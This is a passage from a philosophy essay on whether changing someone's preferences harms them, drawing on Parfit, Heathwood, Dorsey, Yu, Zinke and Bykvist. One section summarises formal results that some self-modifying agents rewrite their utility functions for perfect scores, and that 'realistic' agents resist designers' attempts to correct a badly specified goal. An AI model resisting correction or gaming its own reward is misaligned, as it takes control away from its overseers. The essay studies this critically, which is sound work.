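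In the pill case, this can hold even if *u* does not reflect *p*, because *w*<sub>1</sub> is so much worse than *w*<sub>0</sub>. In the map case, it can hold only if *u* reflects *p*, because *w*<sub>1</sub> is as good as *w*<sub>0</sub> in every respect she cares about.

In practice, few changes are as free of drawbacks as the map. A new interest takes time, money and attention that would have gone to something else. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, a chess robot would resist someone who tried to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Nora's new love of the poem took up the evenings she used to spend with the cello, so she had reason to rank it lower whether or not she cared about keeping her tastes.

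### Three ways for an agent to judge its future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Omohundro's argument mathematically. At each step, an agent acts in the world and selects its utility function for the next step, which may be the one it already has. Each utility function assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every history of actions and observations. That number doesn't depend on whether the agent has changed its own function, so the model assumes no meta-preference. In the notation above, utility depends on *w* but not on *p*.

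There are three types of agent. Let *h*<sub>t</sub> be the history up to and including step *t*, *u*<sub>t</sub> the function the agent has at that step, and *γ* a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. A *hedonistic* agent maximises the expected value of

*u*<sub>t+1</sub>(*h*<sub>t</sub>) + *γ* *u*<sub>t+2</sub>(*h*<sub>t+1</sub>) + *γ*² *u*<sub>t+3</sub>(*h*<sub>t+2</sub>) + …

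so it scores each stage of the future by the function it will have adopted by then. *Ignorant* and *realistic* agents both use their present function throughout:

*u*<sub>t</sub>(*h*<sub>t</sub>) + *γ* *u*<sub>t</sub>(*h*<sub>t+1</sub>) + *γ*² *u*<sub>t</sub>(*h*<sub>t+2</sub>) + …

An ignorant agent predicts its future actions as if it would keep choosing as it does now, whatever utility function it adopts, while a realistic agent accounts for how a new function will change its choices.

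In a small example, an agent either keeps its function or switches to another at the first step, and nothing else happens. At the second step, it plays the cello or reads, and can no longer change its function. Dividing the numbers in Nora's table by 20 puts them in the range from 0 to 1. The old function then gives 0.5 to playing and 0.1 to reading, and the new one gives 0.05 to playing and 1 to reading. With only one step to score, we can ignore *γ*.

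| Type of agent | Expects to do after switching | Score for switching | Score for keeping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Read | 1 (new function) | 0.5 (old function) | Switches |
| Ignorant | Play the cello | 0.5 (old function) | 0.5 (old function) | Either |
| Realistic | Read | 0.1 (old function) | 0.5 (old function) | Keeps |

The hedonistic agent switches because 1 is more than 0.5, but those numbers come from two different functions. Comparing them repeats the mistake of setting Nora's 20 against her 10. The comparison has a definite meaning in the model only because Everitt and colleagues build a common scale into it. The ignorant agent wrongly predicts its own behavior. If it happens to switch, it will read, and its old function will score that at 0.1, not the 0.5 it expected. Only the realistic agent both predicts its behavior correctly and judges the outcome by its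 present function.

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each type of agent. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to adopt a utility function that gives 1 to everything. They illustrate this with a program that is meant to play chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function. After the rewrite, it has a perfect score and no reason to win a game. An ignorant agent expects the same score whether or not it changes itself, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will keep choosing optimally by its original utility function, whatever changes it makes to itself. It may still rewrite its code to run faster, for example, because it avoids only changes that would make it do worse by that function.

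The earlier paper *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved that an agent would not modify its utility function, assuming that it would change itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption. Their realistic agents make only harmless changes, however they break ties.

These theorems are about agents that change themselves, whereas Nora's hypnotist changed her. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* models a closer case, in which the environment can read and rewrite the agent's program. But the realistic agent's scores apply to imposed changes without a new theorem. If someone else switches the agent's function and the agent then reads, the outcome is the same as if the agent had switched it, and the old function still gives that outcome 0.1 rather than 0.5. By the definition of a violation, whoever made the switch violated the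 agent's utility function.

The same model gives a reason not to treat every such violation as a wrong. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified first function. An agent whose function is supposed to change as it learns will likewise have reason to stop itself from learning. Most people would think the designers should correct their mistake, and few of us would want the preferences we had at age ten to have been protected from everything that has changed them since.

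Philosophers have since asked whether goal preservation is a general feature of rational agents or depends on special assumptions. Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and finds that the agent is more likely than not to choose to preserve them, though his two buttons example shows that there are exceptions. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, which one of its authors announced as forthcoming in Philosophical Studies, rejects goal preservation as a requirement of rationality. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal.

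One reply is that the agent still has the goal when it decides to abandon it. In the two-step example, the realistic agent chooses at the first step, when it still has the old function, and switching is worse by that function. Whether switching anyway would be irrational depends on whether a choice must serve the goals the agent has while choosing, as Macintosh thinks it must. Nora, however, didn't choose to switch. Even if she could have given up the cello without being irrational, on Monday she still ranked the hypnotist's outcome below being left alone.

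## How welfare theories count the wish not to be altered

On Monday, Nora ranked being left alone above being hypnotised. Whether she is worse off because the hypnotist went ahead, and by how much, depends on how a theory of welfare counts her wish not to be altered. The theory might add this wish to all her other desires according to its strength, or give it special status because it concerns how her life should go as a whole.

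### A drug that creates a desire every morning

Parfit (1984) compares these two approaches using an imaginary drug in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose you believe that your life goes better the more satisfied desires it contains. Parfit says he will do you a favour by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself. It would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour, but you never will, because he will give you all the supplies you need. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you will spend the rest of your days as you do now.

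You would probably rather not become addicted, and if Parfit addicted you anyway, you would probably always regret it. But your reasons wouldn't be very strong. You might dislike the thought of being addicted to anything, and carrying supplies around would be a nuisance. Your regret could easily be much weaker than the desire you wake up with.

Parfit calls a theory *summative* if it gives each relevant desire a positive number when satisfied and a negative number when frustrated, weights these numbers by the desire's strength, and adds them up. Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 6 and your wish to be free of the addiction has a strength of 2. Each day then adds 6 − 2 = 4 to your total, which comes to 1,460 in a year. On a summative theory, Parfit has therefore done you a favour, which grows the longer you live.

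Parfit finds this implausible, and thinks that people who aren't hedonists should too. It is hard to see how having these desires and satisfying them could be any better for you than never having had them.

Parfit shows that excluding every desire the person would prefer not to have doesn't solve this problem. Under that rule, the meta-preferences of the earlier sections would become vetoes, and Nora's longing for the book would count for nothing as long as she wished she didn't long for it. But if you are in great pain, you strongly desire not to be in that state. You would also prefer not to have this desire, since on Parfit's view a state you didn't dislike wouldn't be painful. Your desire to be out of pain would therefore not count, which would imply that great pain can't be bad for you.

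Someone could narrow the remedy by ignoring only the satisfaction of unwanted desires and still counting their frustration. Pain would then be bad, and the injections would do you no good. But it is also hard to believe that dancing does nothing for the welfare of the woman who loves to dance and, out of shame, wishes she didn't. The narrower version implies this for as long as her shame lasts, however much she loves dancing.

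### Counting only preferences about a life as a whole

Parfit prefers a different solution. He calls a preference *global* if it is about one's whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole, and calls other preferences local. A global theory of welfare counts only the global ones. In the addiction case, these are your initial preference not to become an addict and your later preference to be cured. Both are frustrated, so the drug makes your life worse. The morning desires don't count separately, because you already took them into account when you formed your preference about the addiction.

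Parfit's other argument for global theories compares fifty years of great happiness, achievement and love with a life that goes on indefinitely, is always just worth living, and contains a few small pleasures each day. If we add up satisfied desires, the long life eventually comes out ahead. Parfit doesn't believe it would be the better life, and he expects that he would globally prefer the fifty years whichever life he had. In both arguments, adding up satisfied desires lets many small or empty satisfactions outweigh what the person wants for her life.

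Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, defends summative theories against both arguments. He points out that a summative theory counts global desires too. If Parfit would spend the long life wishing he had the short one, that wish would be frustrated every day, which might well outweigh the small pleasures. We can remove the wish by imagining that he takes each day as it comes and has no global desires, but Heathwood then gives a reason to think the long life really is better. A hundred years seem clearly better than fifty excellent ones, even if each is only 95 per cent as good. Two hundred years at 95 per cent of *that* quality seem better still, and so on. If each of the original years is worth 100, the totals are 5,000, 9,500 and 18,050. Enough of these steps lead to the long, drab life. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a step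 that isn't an improvement, or deny that a series of improvements must end in a better life than it started with.

It is also hard to say which preferences are global. Parfit once hoped to become a philosopher, and as Heathwood observes, even that isn't a preference about his *whole* life. Most global preferences must therefore qualify under the other half of the definition, which covers preferences about a part of one's life considered as a whole. But an addict's injection this morning is part of her life, and when she wants it she is presumably considering it as a whole. Her craving would then be global, and the global theory would have to count it. If we instead call a preference global when no higher-order desire conflicts with it, we may be returning to the remedy that implied that pain was harmless.

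Voorhoeve's extended preferences, which rank combinations of a situation and the preferences a person would have in it, come closer to what Parfit needs to define global preferences. The wish not to be an addict compares a life with the craving to a life without it, whereas the craving is only for an injection. Defining global preferences as those that compare ways of living, including the desires that go with them, would correctly include the wish and exclude the craving.

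Even with a clear line, a global theory leaves out a good deal. The man who takes each day as it comes has no global preferences, so under the theory nothing he enjoys benefits him. Young children may not have any either, and it would be strange if getting what they want never did them any good. The theory is also of little use for small changes such as Nora's fondness for old maps. If she has no preference about her life with or without it, the theory implies that the map on her wall makes her neither better nor worse off.

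Parfit ignores the morning desires because he told you about them in advance, so you have already considered them. This raises a further difficulty for secret interventions. The hypnotist told Nora nothing, so she can't have taken a longing for *The Song of Roland* into account when she decided how she wanted her life to go. A defender of the global theory could appeal to what she would have preferred if she had known, since Parfit at one point describes the theory in terms of what people would prefer if they knew the relevant facts. But then her welfare depends on a preference she may never have had.

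### Whether the addiction does any harm

Heathwood doubts that the addiction case is even possible as Parfit describes it. The addict has a very strong desire for the injection, knows she is getting it, and still wants it while she gets it, yet she feels no pleasure. It is hard to imagine the same of someone eating a food she craves. The lack of pleasure is especially awkward for Parfit because he holds that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while she is having it, which implies that the injections should be pleasant.

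If the experience in Parfit's case is pleasant, it is no longer obvious that anything bad has happened to you. Heathwood notes, citing a standard textbook, that psychologists treat distress or harm as a defining feature of addiction, and Parfit's case involves neither. It resembles one in which a friend introduces you to coffee, which you come to crave each morning and can always get. Heathwood suspects that Parfit's case seems bad largely because of the word "addiction".

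He drew a related distinction earlier, in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019). A person may want something in a merely behavioural sense, meaning she is disposed to try to get it, or she may be genuinely attracted to it. This gives a desire theorist two replies to Parfit. If the drug only disposes you to seek the injection, the theorist can deny that your desire is the kind that matters to welfare. If the drug makes the injection truly appealing, she can accept that you benefit from getting it. Parfit's case seems to draw its force from something in between, a desire strong enough to count toward welfare but for something that doesn't appeal to the person.

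The addict still differs from the coffee drinker in wishing she weren't addicted. Heathwood grants this but sees no reason why a weaker wish should override stronger desires that are satisfied every day. He compares her to someone with a severe religious upbringing who is averse to innocent pleasures that she regularly gets. It would be best for that person to lose the aversion, but if she can't, she is still better off with the pleasures than without them.

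This is a good reply to Parfit's case, where your wish to be free of the drug rests on little more than dislike of the idea. It is less persuasive when the wish has better grounds, as Nora's does. She doesn't want to lose the cello, and her aversion to the hypnosis isn't left over from a strict childhood. Still, the reply gives defenders of global theories reason to explain why a wish should count for more just because it is about a larger part of life. If Nora's wish counts heavily because she cares about it a great deal, a summative theory can already account for that.

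### When the drug changes the global preference too

Parfit assumes that you would always regret the addiction. The case is therefore easy for a global theory, because you would prefer not to be an addict whether or not he injected you. He thinks countless real cases are like this. But a slightly different drug could also make you glad to be addicted. You would then globally prefer a life without the drug if he didn't inject you, and a life with it if he did.

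The problem also arises without drugs. Bricker (1980) points out in *Prudence* that our values change throughout our lives, so a person's conception of the good at one time may conflict radically with her conception at another. A theory that judges a life by the person's view of her life as a whole needs to specify from which time that view is taken.

We might go by the preferences she actually has, but an example from Parfit shows how this can lead to a contradiction. You can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*. You stay at home and never regret it, which seems to show that you had the better evening. But you might never have regretted going to the party either. If a lack of regret were enough to show which evening was better, each would have been better than the other.

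Parfit answers by comparing the strength of the preferences you have in the life you choose with the strength of those you would have had otherwise. If you would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read the play, the play gives you the better evening. But by this rule, the injection of the modified drug is better for you whenever the drug makes you gladder to be an addict than you would otherwise be to have escaped addiction. On the global theory, the original injection made you worse off only because the drug left your global preferences unchanged.

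Heathwood tests this further with a case he calls the Brand-New Life, which uses Bricker's idea of a complacency pill. An eccentric billionaire offers to move you to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you don't want to meet and a career that doesn't interest you. You may never see your present friends or family again. The pill will gradually make you want all of this and stop missing your old life, which was a good one with its ups and downs. Far more of the desires you have in the new life will be satisfied.

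Following the philosopher Eden Lin, Heathwood distinguishes two ways to judge the offer. The *same-world* approach judges each life by the desires you would have in it, so the new life is better for you. The *actual-world* approach judges both lives by the desires you have in your actual life. If you refuse, the new life would have been worse for you, but if you accept, it is better than the one you gave up. Heathwood finds this bizarre and perhaps incoherent. He also thinks the actual-world approach is wrong about ordinary choices. It implies that someone who has no desire to try an unfamiliar cuisine, but would love it if she did, would be better off sticking to the dull meals she now prefers.

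He therefore accepts that the Brand-New Life would be better for him. He adds that he wouldn't even consider taking it, and that refusing doesn't seem irrational, although he leaves open what would make it rational. A theory of welfare ranks lives by how good they would be for someone, but we need a further principle to move from that ranking to what she has reason to choose. The authority of the wish not to be altered might come from that principle instead of from the theory of welfare.

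### Faith and the pill

Dale Dorsey does this in his work on prudence, meaning what a person ought to do for her own sake. His main example, which Yu also discusses, is Faith, a highly regarded Air Force pilot who has long wanted to become an astronaut. She can take the final tests, or she can take a pill that will permanently change her desires so that she wants to be an earthbound pilot instead. To keep the comparison simple, Yu assumes that Faith will become an astronaut if she takes the tests, that she currently has no desire to be a pilot, and that the new desire would be exactly as strong as the old one.

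Parfit's drug added thousands of new desires, whereas Faith's pill replaces one desire with another of the same strength. She will get what she wants either way, so on the standard desire-satisfaction theory it seems that the two lives are equally good for her and that she should be indifferent between them. Dorsey disagrees. He thinks she ought to become an astronaut for her own sake.

A desire theorist can't reply that being an astronaut is objectively the better career, because on her theory a career is good for someone only if they want it. Dorsey doesn't rely on that claim, since he thinks Faith would have more reason to take the tests even if the two careers were equally good in themselves.

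His solution uses a *prudential ordering*, a list of the things that would benefit a person at a given time, with the things she wants more ranked higher. Being an astronaut is on Faith's list and being a pilot isn't. In Dorsey's view, the strength of her reason to act depends on whether the act would bring about things on her ordering and how high they rank, not on how well off it would leave her in total. So she has a reason to take the tests, but the prospect of being a contented pilot gives her no reason to take the pill. Dorsey calls changing one's future ordering "aprudent" at best, meaning that prudential reasons count neither for nor against it.

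Dorsey gives past and future orderings the same weight as present ones. If Faith takes the pill, being a pilot will be on every ordering she has from then on, which would seem to be an excellent reason to take it. Dorsey rules this out by holding that a fact can't count in favour of an act if it becomes a reason only because she performs the act. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, therefore reads the view as counting something only if it is on one of her orderings whichever option she chooses.

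This fits what many people want to say about Nora. Owning the book would be good for her only because of the hypnosis, so it can't count in favour of hypnotising her. Once she longs for the book, however, the hypnotist has a reason to give it to her. Dorsey's view also doesn't require Nora to be worse off on Tuesday, since he accepts that Faith would be equally well off with either career.

### Reasons to change what one wants

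The price of the view is that the benefits of a new desire can never be a reason to acquire it, even if the person would be far better off. Yu offers three counterexamples:

- You like Japanese food and have never tried Burmese food, so you want the Japanese meal more. If you tried the Burmese one, you would love it and want it much more strongly than you have ever wanted Japanese food.
- You want to be a violinist but have no musical talent. If you tried, you would struggle to make ends meet and think little of yourself. You are very good at engineering, and as an engineer you would be happy and comfortable.
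- A man strongly wants to be taller than he is. Nothing can change his height, but he would be much better off if he could come to want to be exactly as tall as he is.

In each case, you seem to have at least some reason to change what you want, or to do something that will change it. The violinist is probably the weakest example. She presumably already wants to pay her rent and respect herself, so her present ordering includes these goods, and Dorsey could perhaps treat engineering as a means to them. The diner may likewise already want to enjoy her dinner, whatever it is. Yu finds the man's height the most compelling case, because his existing desire can't be satisfied at all. But we tend to imagine that he feels miserable about his height, and he would surely like to stop feeling that way.

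Heathwood has a case that blocks this kind of reply. Steven has major depression, and either of two drugs would cure him completely. One would also make him prefer cold weather, and the other warm weather. He lives in Fargo, North Dakota, and will stay there for the rest of his life. He doesn't now care about the weather, or even about whether he will later live in a climate he likes. Clearly he should take the drug that will make him like the cold. Yet living in a cold climate will be on his ordering only if he takes that drug, so on Dorsey's view it can't count in the drug's favour.

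If a preference that Steven doesn't yet have can give him a reason to choose one drug over another, it is hard to explain why Faith's future preference shouldn't count at all. But Steven is choosing between two changes, and neither would destroy an attachment he already has. His case shows that someone who is going to alter a person's preferences anyway should choose new ones that the world will satisfy. It doesn't by itself show that satisfying the new preferences is as good as satisfying the person's existing ones.

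Heathwood argues for that stronger claim by changing Faith's case. In the new version there is no pill, but Faith would come to prefer being a pilot if she thought about her decision a little longer. It would be odd to tell her that she is making a mistake by thinking. In another case, a man called Riesen is choosing between white and grey paint for his new house. He now prefers white but would prefer grey if he reflected for longer, and he will be happy with whichever he picks. It doesn't matter, for his own sake, whether he picks white now or reflects and picks grey.

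According to Heathwood, three features of the original story mislead us. We dislike mind-altering pills, Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for a long time, and being an astronaut seems the greater achievement. Riesen's case has none of these features, and the preference for satisfying existing desires seems to disappear in it. Heathwood concludes that it is just as prudent for Faith to take the pill.

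He also points out that people who disagree with him about Faith needn't follow Dorsey in separating her reasons from her welfare. They could adopt a theory Henry Sidgwick described, on which a person's future good is what she would *now* want on the whole if she fully foresaw and imagined the consequences of her options. If Faith would still prefer to be an astronaut, then that life is better for her, and this is why she should choose it. But because the theory depends on what she would want now, it may favour the pilot's life once she has taken the pill.

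### Faith's hidden desires

Yu agrees with Dorsey that Faith should take the tests, but thinks the standard theory already implies this. The case description mentions only one of her desires, and we naturally credit her with others that we would have in her place. She probably wants to keep a desire so central to who she is and to avoid an artificial change to her psychology. Yu adds a third desire, to live a meaningful life. Following the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, Yu takes this to be a coherent life of setting, pursuing and achieving goals, in which pride and the admiration of others are fitting. Faith has worked for years to become an astronaut, and taking the pill would mean giving up at the last moment for no apparent reason.

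This third desire resembles Parfit's global preferences because it concerns the shape of her life rather than any one event in it. But Yu adds it to the total like any other desire. Any one of the three desires would break the tie.

To show how this works, Yu supposes that Faith has just one hidden desire, to keep wanting to be an astronaut, with a strength of 3. Her desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 5, as does the desire to be a pilot that the pill would create. If she takes the tests, both of her present desires are satisfied. If she takes the pill, she satisfies the new career desire but frustrates the hidden one. (This assumes that the pill can frustrate a wish that it may also erase.)

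One objection is that the pill could do more. It could also give Faith a *counter-desire*, a desire to lose her wish to be an astronaut, which the pill itself would satisfy. Yu considers counter-desires of two strengths:

| Option | Sum | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|
| Take the tests | 5 + 3 | 8 |
| Take the pill | 5 − 3 | 2 |
| Take a pill that adds a counter-desire of strength 3 | 5 − 3 + 3 | 5 |
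| Take a pill that adds a counter-desire of strength 6 | 5 − 3 + 6 | 8 |

A counter-desire of 3 cancels only the frustration of the hidden desire. The pill also deprives Faith of the satisfaction she would have had from keeping her desire. In general, let *h* be the strength of the hidden desire and *k* that of the counter-desire. The tests give 5 + *h* and the pill gives 5 − *h* + *k*, so the tests are better if and only if *k* < 2*h*.

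The factor of 2 depends on counting Faith's wish as a benefit to her even when nothing happens to it. Perhaps keeping the desires she wants to keep adds to a person's welfare, but it would also be natural to think that a wish not to be altered matters only when someone acts against it. On that view, the tests give 5 and the ordinary pill still gives 2, but a counter-desire of 3 is already enough for a tie.

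Yu accepts that a counter-desire of 6 makes the two options equal and that Faith should then be indifferent between them for her own sake. Some readers will still think she should become an astronaut. Yu suggests they may be thinking about what she should do all things considered, since self-respect might give her a strong reason to take her existing commitments seriously.

Yu also accepts that if Faith had no hidden desires, she should be indifferent. Suppose a small child who wants chocolate ice cream could either have it or swap her desire for an equally strong one for vanilla and have that. Neither option would be better for her. This is close to Heathwood's view of Riesen, and the two philosophers disagree less than they seem to. Heathwood treats our aversion to mind-altering pills as a distraction from his question, whereas Yu treats it as evidence of a desire that Faith probably has.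 The standard theory should count that desire if she has it, but if she doesn't, readers who feel the aversion should try to set it aside.

A person's hidden desires do not always favour staying the same. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post that draws on Dorsey, considers someone who may care more about his well-being as such than about his spouse, friends, philosophy and mountain biking combined. If he does, his own attitudes could favour a pill that replaced all these attachments with others that brought him more well-being. On Yu's view, that would count in favour of taking it.

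The arithmetic is more troubling when someone else gives Faith the pill. Yu's discussion stops at the tie, but a counter-desire of 7 would give 5 − 3 + 7 = 9, and she would be better off with the pill than as an astronaut. The pill could produce the same score without a counter-desire if it made her want to be a pilot with a strength of 12 instead of 5, since 12 − 3 = 9. Many weaker desires would have the same effect, as in Parfit's case, where a new one arrives every morning.

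So when a defence against imposed preferences rests on the strength of the wish to stay the same, a strong enough imposed preference can overcome it. Nora's wish makes it harder for the hypnotist to benefit her, but he decides how strongly she will long for the book, and can make that longing outweigh whatever she wanted on Monday. How strong the longing must be also varies from person to person in a way that seems unrelated to how objectionable the hypnosis is. If Nora had a more easygoing sister who felt only a mild wish to stay as she was, a much weaker longing would be enough to make the same treatment good for her.

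Yu's appeal to self-respect gives Faith a reason to stand by her own commitments, but a hypnotist who overrides Nora's commitments isn't failing to respect himself. To object to this even when she gains from it, we would need a reason for him to respect what she cares about, and that reason couldn't come from her welfare.

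## Changing the meta-preference first

The hypnotist could remove Nora's wish to stay as she is before he changes anything else. She would then no longer mind the later changes, so he may not need to outweigh that wish. Zinke proposes this procedure in reply to an objection to satisfying people by changing their preferences.

The objection relies on higher-order preferences, which are preferences about lower-order preferences. Ann, the teenager with the terrible voice, wants to be a pop star. She also has a second-order preference that nobody change this ambition, which her parents frustrate if they interest her in painting. Zinke's more serious example is her own strong preference that no neuroscientist alter her preference not to commit suicide today. If people have many strong preferences like this, changing what they want will usually reduce their preference satisfaction overall.

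Zinke replies that the objection only shows where to begin. Ann's parents should first remove her wish that nobody change her ambition. This doesn't go against the wish, since her ambition is still intact. Then they change the ambition, and she no longer has any preference against this. If she also has a third-order wish that protects the second-order one, they must start there. If the hierarchy has no top, they must change all the relevant preferences at once. This would be very hard, but Zinke is asking what would be good, not what parents can manage.

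The reply concerns frustration and doesn't answer the charge that the hypnotist violated Nora's utility function. On Monday, she would presumably rank ordinary hypnosis at least as high as an outcome in which he first stops her minding and then makes her long for the book.

The same procedure works on any preference. A guest who wants to smash his host's favourite vase could first make the host stop caring about it. Breaking the vase would then frustrate none of the host's preferences. A preference utilitarian can accept that the host has lost nothing that matters to him, but most people would think the guest had merely found a clever way to get away with it.

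### A wish that covers itself

Suppose Ann's wish is "let no preference of mine be changed, this one included". In a footnote, Zinke points out that such a wish has no place in the hierarchy, because it would have to be of a higher order than itself. Ann's parents can't remove a higher wish first, and removing this one would itself go against what Ann wished. Zinke concedes that if such preferences make sense, nobody can change them without violating them, by which she means frustrating them.

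Meta-preferences that apply to themselves do seem to make sense. A club can have a rule that members may change the rules, including this one, only by a two-thirds vote. Hardly anyone has a wish as broad as Ann's, since it would rule out coming to like olives. But Nora might well want nobody to secretly tamper with her preferences, including this one. If she learned that the hypnotist planned to start by removing her objection to hypnosis, she would probably be more alarmed.

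Zinke adds that other satisfactions can outweigh this one frustration. If the wish has a strength of 10 and the new preferences bring satisfactions worth 11, the total still rises. So a wish that covers itself makes an intervention harder to justify but, like Faith's wish to keep her ambition, can't rule it out.

The concession creates a problem for the rest of the reply. When the hypnotist removes a wish that covers itself, what it was against happens at the moment the wish ends, and Zinke counts this as a violation. But if he changes an endless hierarchy at once, every wish in it ends at the same moment as the preference it protected. By the same reasoning, each of those wishes would be frustrated too. Zinke could avoid this by saying that an event can't frustrate a wish that it also ends, but then she would have nothing to concede about the wish that covers itself.

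This depends on whether a wish about the future still counts once the person has lost it. Ann wanted nobody ever to change her ambition, and somebody did. Zinke's definition of satisfaction doesn't specify whether she must still want this when the change happens.

### Whether a desire counts only while someone has it

Richard Brandt defended a desire theory of welfare but later abandoned it because he thought it couldn't deal with changing desires. Heathwood (2006) illustrates the problem in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* with a man who has wanted all his life to have rock and roll on his fiftieth birthday. A week beforehand, his tastes change and he wants easy listening instead. If all his desires count, decades of wanting rock and roll seem to outweigh a week of wanting something else, so his friends should make him listen to music he no longer wants.

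Counting only what he wants now doesn't work either. Suppose he wants to play pushpin, a simple game, but will lose interest tomorrow and want poetry for the rest of his life. A permanent supply of pushpin would not be better for him than a permanent supply of poetry.

Heathwood's solution is to count a desire as satisfied only if the person gets what they want while they want it. The man should then have easy listening on his birthday and, in the other case, poetry. If the same applies to frustration, this supports Zinke's reply, because Nora never wants her tastes left alone at a time when someone has already changed them.

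The version of the theory that Heathwood prefers in that paper has the stranger implication that the hypnotist's secrecy makes Nora better off. On this version, welfare consists in believing that one is getting what one wants, including what one now wants for the future. On Monday, Nora wants nobody to tamper with her tastes and believes that nobody will, which is good for her. By Tuesday, the wish has gone. If the hypnotist had warned her, she would have spent Monday believing that he was about to frustrate her wish. Forrester's theory in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* avoids part of this result because it requires the person to be aware that she has what she wants, and nobody can be aware of something that isn't so. Nora's mistaken confidence would therefore do her no good.

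Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, discusses choices that would change what a person prefers. In one case, if you marry, you will adopt such high standards for marriage that you will prefer to be unmarried, but if you stay single, you will prefer to be married. In another, a philosopher can teach in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will prefer whichever life he chooses. Bykvist concludes that how good a life is for you does not depend on how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. He reaches the same conclusion in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006).

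He supports this by showing that two attractive principles contradict each other. Let positive numbers stand for liking a life, negative numbers for disliking it, and 0 for indifference:

| | Attitude to life A | Attitude to life B |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads life A | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life B | 8 | 6 |

Whichever life she leads, she prefers A, so A seems better for her. But she would be indifferent to A if she led it, and she would like B if she led that. If a life is good for someone if and only if she likes it while leading it, then B is good for her and A isn't, so A can't be better for her. Bykvist therefore gives up the idea that preferences between two lives determine which is better.

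Bykvist's conclusion excludes the wish Nora would have gone on having if the hypnotist had left her alone. It doesn't exclude the wish she had on Monday, because she had that wish in the life she actually leads. Bykvist sets aside conflicts between attitudes at different times by assuming that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout any one life, so the model can't settle whether a wish from Monday still counts on Tuesday.

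### Past desires and wishes about what happens after death

Some philosophers think that past desires count too. Bricker describes a most prudent life as one in which a person always acts to best coordinate and satisfy his past, present and future desires. In *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, Bruckner argues that satisfying a past desire now makes the person's life better at an earlier time. He begins with desires that take a while to satisfy, and argues that if welfare can depend on a stretch of time, it can also depend on events separated by a longer gap.

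This can be defended against the objection that it requires causes to work backwards, because a later event can make something true of an earlier time without causing anything then. When a woman wins a famous prize, it becomes true that her first teacher once taught a future prizewinner. Similarly, the hypnosis could make it true that Nora's wish to keep her tastes was always going to be frustrated, and the years in which she had that wish might have gone less well for her as a result.

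Wishes about what happens after one's death give this view some of its strongest support. *Desire's Own Reasons*, a paper about what makes desires correct, gives the example of wishing to be remembered. Nobody can still have this wish when it comes true. If a desire counts only while someone has it, then a woman's life went equally well whether her friends remember her fondly or forget her within a week. Heathwood accepts that satisfying a person's desire after her death does nothing for her welfare. Many people would find that hard to believe, at least when the wish was important to her.

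Even if posthumous wishes count, Nora's Monday wish might not. The woman who wanted her friends to remember her never changed her mind, whereas the man with the birthday did. If we think her wish still counts and his doesn't, then a wish can still count after the person who had it dies, even though some changes of mind cancel it.

### Counting past desires in some cases only

Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, treats desires about the past differently from desires about the future. At twenty-one, Gary wants to live in Japan some day. He loses all interest in this during his twenties, and at thirty his company sends him there. Choo thinks that living in Japan doesn't benefit him. Helen liked singing karaoke at university and didn't care whether she sang well. At fifty she takes singing seriously and wants to have sung well back then. Choo thinks that if she did,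 this benefits her at fifty, when she has the desire.

On Choo's view, Nora's wish that nobody alter her tastes can't count against the hypnosis, because the wish was about the future and she lost it before it could be frustrated. The view also makes the hypnotist's work easier, since he could give Nora desires about her own past, such as a desire to have had exactly the childhood she had. Nothing could frustrate that desire later, and he wouldn't have to buy her anything to satisfy it.

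Another approach is to examine what the person originally wanted. Yu draws on the philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley, who argue that most desires are conditional. For example, you may want to watch a film tonight only if you still feel like it then. If you don't, your earlier desire is cancelled rather than satisfied or frustrated. This is a natural way to understand the man who wanted rock and roll, since he probably wanted his friends to play it only if he still liked it.

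Not every desire is conditional in this way. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even in a future in which he has become dishonest and lazy. He thinks ideals are typically like this. Someone may want to be married because she believes marriage is sacred, and her reason doesn't depend on whether she will still feel the same way.

Nora's wish that nobody tamper with her tastes probably isn't conditional on her continuing to have it. It would be of little use if it lapsed whenever somebody tampered with it, though she may be content for it to lapse if she changes her own mind. Similarly, a creditor can cancel a debt by forgiving it, but the debtor can't cancel it by making the creditor forget. If this is right, someone who removes Nora's wish before changing her tastes still frustrates it.

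This approach fits the cases of the birthday, the woman who hopes her friends will remember her, and Nora better than a rule that past desires always count or a rule that they never do. But even an unconditional wish can seem to lose its importance. Suppose a young radical wants never to own property, whatever he may come to think later. By fifty he has changed his mind and happily owns a house. It is hard to believe that the house makes his life worse for him in any respect. So the fact that a past wish went unfulfilled is not enough to show that the person is worse off.

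### Faith's sums under each answer

The answer matters considerably for Faith, the pilot whose pill would replace her wish to be an astronaut. In Yu's calculation, her ambition and the pill's new desire each have a strength of 5, and her wish to keep the ambition has a strength of 3, so taking the tests scores 8. The pill might also add a counter-desire to lose the ambition.

Yu's sums include Faith's erased wish to keep her ambition, as a frustrated preference, but leave out the erased ambition itself. The first and last rows below, which are not in Yu's article, apply the same numbers to the other answers.

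| Erased desires that still count | Pill alone | Pill with a counter-desire of 3 | Counter-desire needed to tie with the tests |
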